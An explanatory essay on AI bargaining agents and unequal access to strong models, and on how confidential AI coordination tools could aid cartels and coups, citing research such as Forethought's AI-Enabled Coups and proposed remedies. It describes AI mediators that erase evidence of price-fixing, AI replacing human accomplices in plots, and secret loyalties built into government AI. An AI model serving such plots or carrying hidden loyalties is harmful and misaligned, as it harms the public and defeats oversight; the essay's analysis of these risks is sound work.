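Some of the best bargaining models may be free to download. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI negotiators, found that Doubao 2.0 Pro settled after about two rounds and kept about 55% of the available gain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.1 took four to five rounds and kept at least 75%. GLM belongs to a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

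An AI can also help the people it bargains with. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with each colour worth a different amount to each player. When players could let an AI delegate trade for them, the delegates proposed better swaps, and players who weren't using one gained 21.6% more. Many swaps in the game benefited both sides, whereas in haggling over a bicycle one side's gain is the other's loss. Everyone in a group had access to the same tool, so the trial didn't test what happens when only the richest player can afford it.

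People may also turn down a tool that would help them. Only 19% of participants liked the delegate best, and 44% preferred an adviser whose suggestions they could reject. They often changed or ignored the adviser's suggestions, which reduced the gains from trading. Offering a free agent may therefore do little for people who don't want to hand over control.

### Who could use the best models

The gap between those with the strongest models and everyone else widened in 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to theirs. Developers also use their new models before anyone else does. The restrictions keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, so equal access would reduce safety. But they mainly concern cyber abilities, so people with access may have a smaller advantage in ordinary bargaining.

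Open-weight models limit how long such an advantage lasts. Anthropic's chief executive estimated that DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Even a short lag could matter in a race or a one-off negotiation, but matters much less for routine shopping. Sharp and colleagues add that people who download a model still need computing power and engineers to run it well.

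The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But the best service can still be expensive. In December 2024 OpenAI introduced a $200-a-month subscription, ten times the price of its ordinary paid plan, that gave the model more computing power for hard questions. Cheaper models help someone fill in a tax form regardless of what other people use, but they help in a negotiation only if the other side's agent doesn't improve just as fast.

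Use also varies widely between countries. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that people in Singapore used Claude about 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's working-age population, and people in Nigeria about 0.2 times as much. These figures cover one company's product. Sharp and colleagues note that ChatGPT has grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, partly because people can use it in ordinary language. They also warn that governments, which already restrict exports of AI chips, could allow only weaker versions of AI agents to be sold abroad. A poor country might then negotiate a trade deal using an agent that the other side had deliberately limited.

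### How confidential tools could help cartels and coups

Companies that want to fix prices have to agree on a price, check that nobody undercuts it and avoid leaving evidence. A confidential mediator could collect each company's costs, propose a price and erase the discussion. A sealed inspector could then read everyone's sales records and report only whether each company had kept to the deal. Inspections that make it unprofitable to cheat on a pause in AI development would work just as well for companies fixing prices.

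Competition authorities often depend on a cartel member who confesses in return for leniency and hands over emails. If AI agents did the negotiating, fewer employees would know about the cartel and there might be no emails. Companies may not need an agreement to keep prices high. Sharp and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, which found in simulations that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

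A coup has always needed many people to cooperate or at least stay quiet. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this need in three ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that a government later relies on. Or a few people could have sole access to AI with exceptional abilities in strategy, weapons design or hacking.

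If each person who knows about a plot has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 63% when 100 people know and about 5% when only five know. Replacing the other 95 people with AI therefore makes the plot much safer for its leaders.

The coordination tools could help plotters find each other too. Forethought describes "background networking", in which AI helpers search private profiles for people with matching interests and introduce them. This could help two chief executives discover that they both want to pause AI development. It could also help two generals discover that they both want to remove the president, without either having to risk saying so first. Forethought warns that if the profiles are fully private, criminals could use them to collude, but if too many people can see them, governments and companies could use them for surveillance.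 It doesn't know how best to settle this trade-off.

### Whether outsiders could fight back with the same tools

The victims of a conspiracy usually lose more in total than the conspirators gain, but each victim may lose very little. If five companies secretly raise the price of a product by £1 and 50 million people buy it once a year, the companies gain an average of £10 million each per year, but no customer would spend a day investigating a £1 loss. An AI agent that could watch prices for a few pence and join a shared complaint would make resistance worthwhile. Cheap AI could therefore help scattered victims more than it helps companies that already have lawyers.

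In a comment on a forum post by Lizka Vaintrob, one supporter of the tools argued that it is often easier to check whether a proposal concentrates power than to write one that doesn't, which gives defenders an advantage if they can see the proposals. People who would be harmed by a secret deal also have a strong reason to block it. But they first have to foresee it and organise, and a clever plotter can hide the features that a checker would look for. The commenter concluded that the matter was confusing.

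Outsiders have the best chance of detecting harmful collusion when it leaves public traces, such as prices, bids for contracts or the text of a proposed law. Even then, high prices can have innocent causes, and a secret agreement may be impossible to prove. Plotters against a government may leave no trace until they act. Another reader of Vaintrob's post worried that a government with authoritarian tendencies could get better strategic tools before the public and use them to entrench its power without anyone learning that the tools existed.

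The order in which people get the tools also matters. Five companies can start using a mediator within a week, much faster than 50 million customers can organise. If the companies form a cartel, a court can still fine them and order compensation ten years later, but a successful coup may leave no independent court. The claim that outsiders can use the same tools is therefore fairly reassuring about price-fixing but much less so about seizures of power.

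### The case for "defense-favoured" tools

Forethought accepts that coordination tools could help companies collude against the public, help small groups plot coups, and make people more selfish if software replaces the social pressure to behave well. It still wants to speed up some of them, for three reasons. People may need better coordination to handle advanced AI safely. Somebody will build the tools anyway, and early builders can influence how seriously the field takes the dangers and how widely it shares the tools. Some uses, such as helping a group discuss a decision in the open, have little potential for harm.

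Forethought calls the versions it wants "defense-favoured". One example is "charter tech", software that reads the rules of an organisation or a country and predicts how people could abuse them. A citizens' group could use it to find a loophole that lets a president postpone elections, but so could the president's advisers. Forethought therefore regards this tool as safe only if many people have it and can see how it works.

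The second reason deserves some scepticism, because companies racing to build powerful AI also argue that others would build it anyway. It justifies working on the tools only if early builders influence what comes later. They might, since people tend to keep using tools they already trust, but this would help a careless early builder just as much.

Forethought says it isn't yet confident which parts of the design space are best and hasn't seen convincing analysis from anyone else. This is a serious gap, because the tools that could do most about an AI race seem to be among the riskiest. A tool for secret mediation between two laboratories and a sealed inspection system in a data centre are both confidential by design, and Forethought is most worried about confidential tools.

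Limiting what the tools accept could partly separate the two groups. An AI mediator could refuse to discuss prices, and it could tell a regulator that two companies had met without revealing what they said. But companies could describe a price agreement in other terms, and a rival government would not accept a mediator that reported to Washington.

### Remedies for unequal access

Each of these remedies would move some advantage from stronger parties to weaker ones.

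| Remedy | Who bears the cost | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| A public AI agent for every citizen | Taxpayers | Legislature |
| Open-weight models | The developer, which gives up some sales | One capable developer |
| Subsidised access for weaker parties | Taxpayers or donors | Whoever pays |
| Matching agents of similar ability | Users with stronger agents | Marketplaces |
| Disclosing the use of AI in negotiation | People who receive worse offers as a result | Lawmakers or marketplaces |
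| AI tools for inspectors and auditors | Oversight bodies | Existing bodies for simple versions, lawmakers for wider access |

**Public agents.** Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled to an AI agent good enough to help them pursue their own goals. A basic agent would be enough to claim a benefit or appeal against a parking fine, because the result doesn't depend on anyone else's agent. It would not be enough to negotiate with a company whose agent is much better. Governments have a mixed record with digital services, and Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition.

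Releasing open models is the remedy that needs the least agreement, since one developer can act alone. It is also the hardest to reverse, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Releasing a model with critical cyber abilities would make bargaining more equal, but it would also give those abilities to criminals.

A voucher that subsidizes a better agent could work like legal aid. In Project Deal, the stronger model was worth about $2.50 on a $20 item, so a seller should pay for it whenever the extra cost of running it is lower. For a large contract, though, the richer side could respond to a subsidy by buying even more computing power. If the two sides are only negotiating over price, both then spend more to divide the same total gain.

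Several writers have proposed credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability, according to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026). A shopper with a basic agent might then avoid an unequal negotiation, but strong sellers could refuse to join. The article leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than existing inequality, and suggests that agents could reduce online platforms' power over their users.

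People in Project Deal didn't notice that they had weaker agents, so it seems sensible to tell people what they are facing. But disclosure can also hurt people who rely on AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three, in which any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. Each player saw the others labelled "Human" or "AI", although all were human.

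In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled as human. When players labelled as human made the first offer to one opponent of each kind, they offered the "AI" 2.4 points and the "human" 3.3. About 71% of the earnings gap came from worse terms and the rest from being left out of deals more often. The penalty was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, although the experiment couldn't rule out a modest difference.

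Godazgar and colleagues tested Americans in a simple online game, and real AI agents might bargain differently from the people who carried the label. Still, the result suggests a general duty to disclose would do the most harm to people who use AI because they can't afford a human negotiator. Lawmakers could require disclosure only from large businesses, which would warn customers without exposing them to the same penalty.

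**Oversight.** Forethought proposes that AI systems compare an institution's internal records with its public statements and report contradictions to a human inspector. It gives the example of the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon accounting system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Inspectors who already have legal access to records could use simple versions now. Continuous access to everything an institution does would probably need new laws, and the institution would have reasons to resist them.

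Oversight tools are the only remedy here that deals directly with collusion and coups, since giving everyone a better negotiator doesn't reveal a secret plot. But a government planning to stay in power illegally could falsify the records it submits, or use the tools to search its opponents' records for mistakes.
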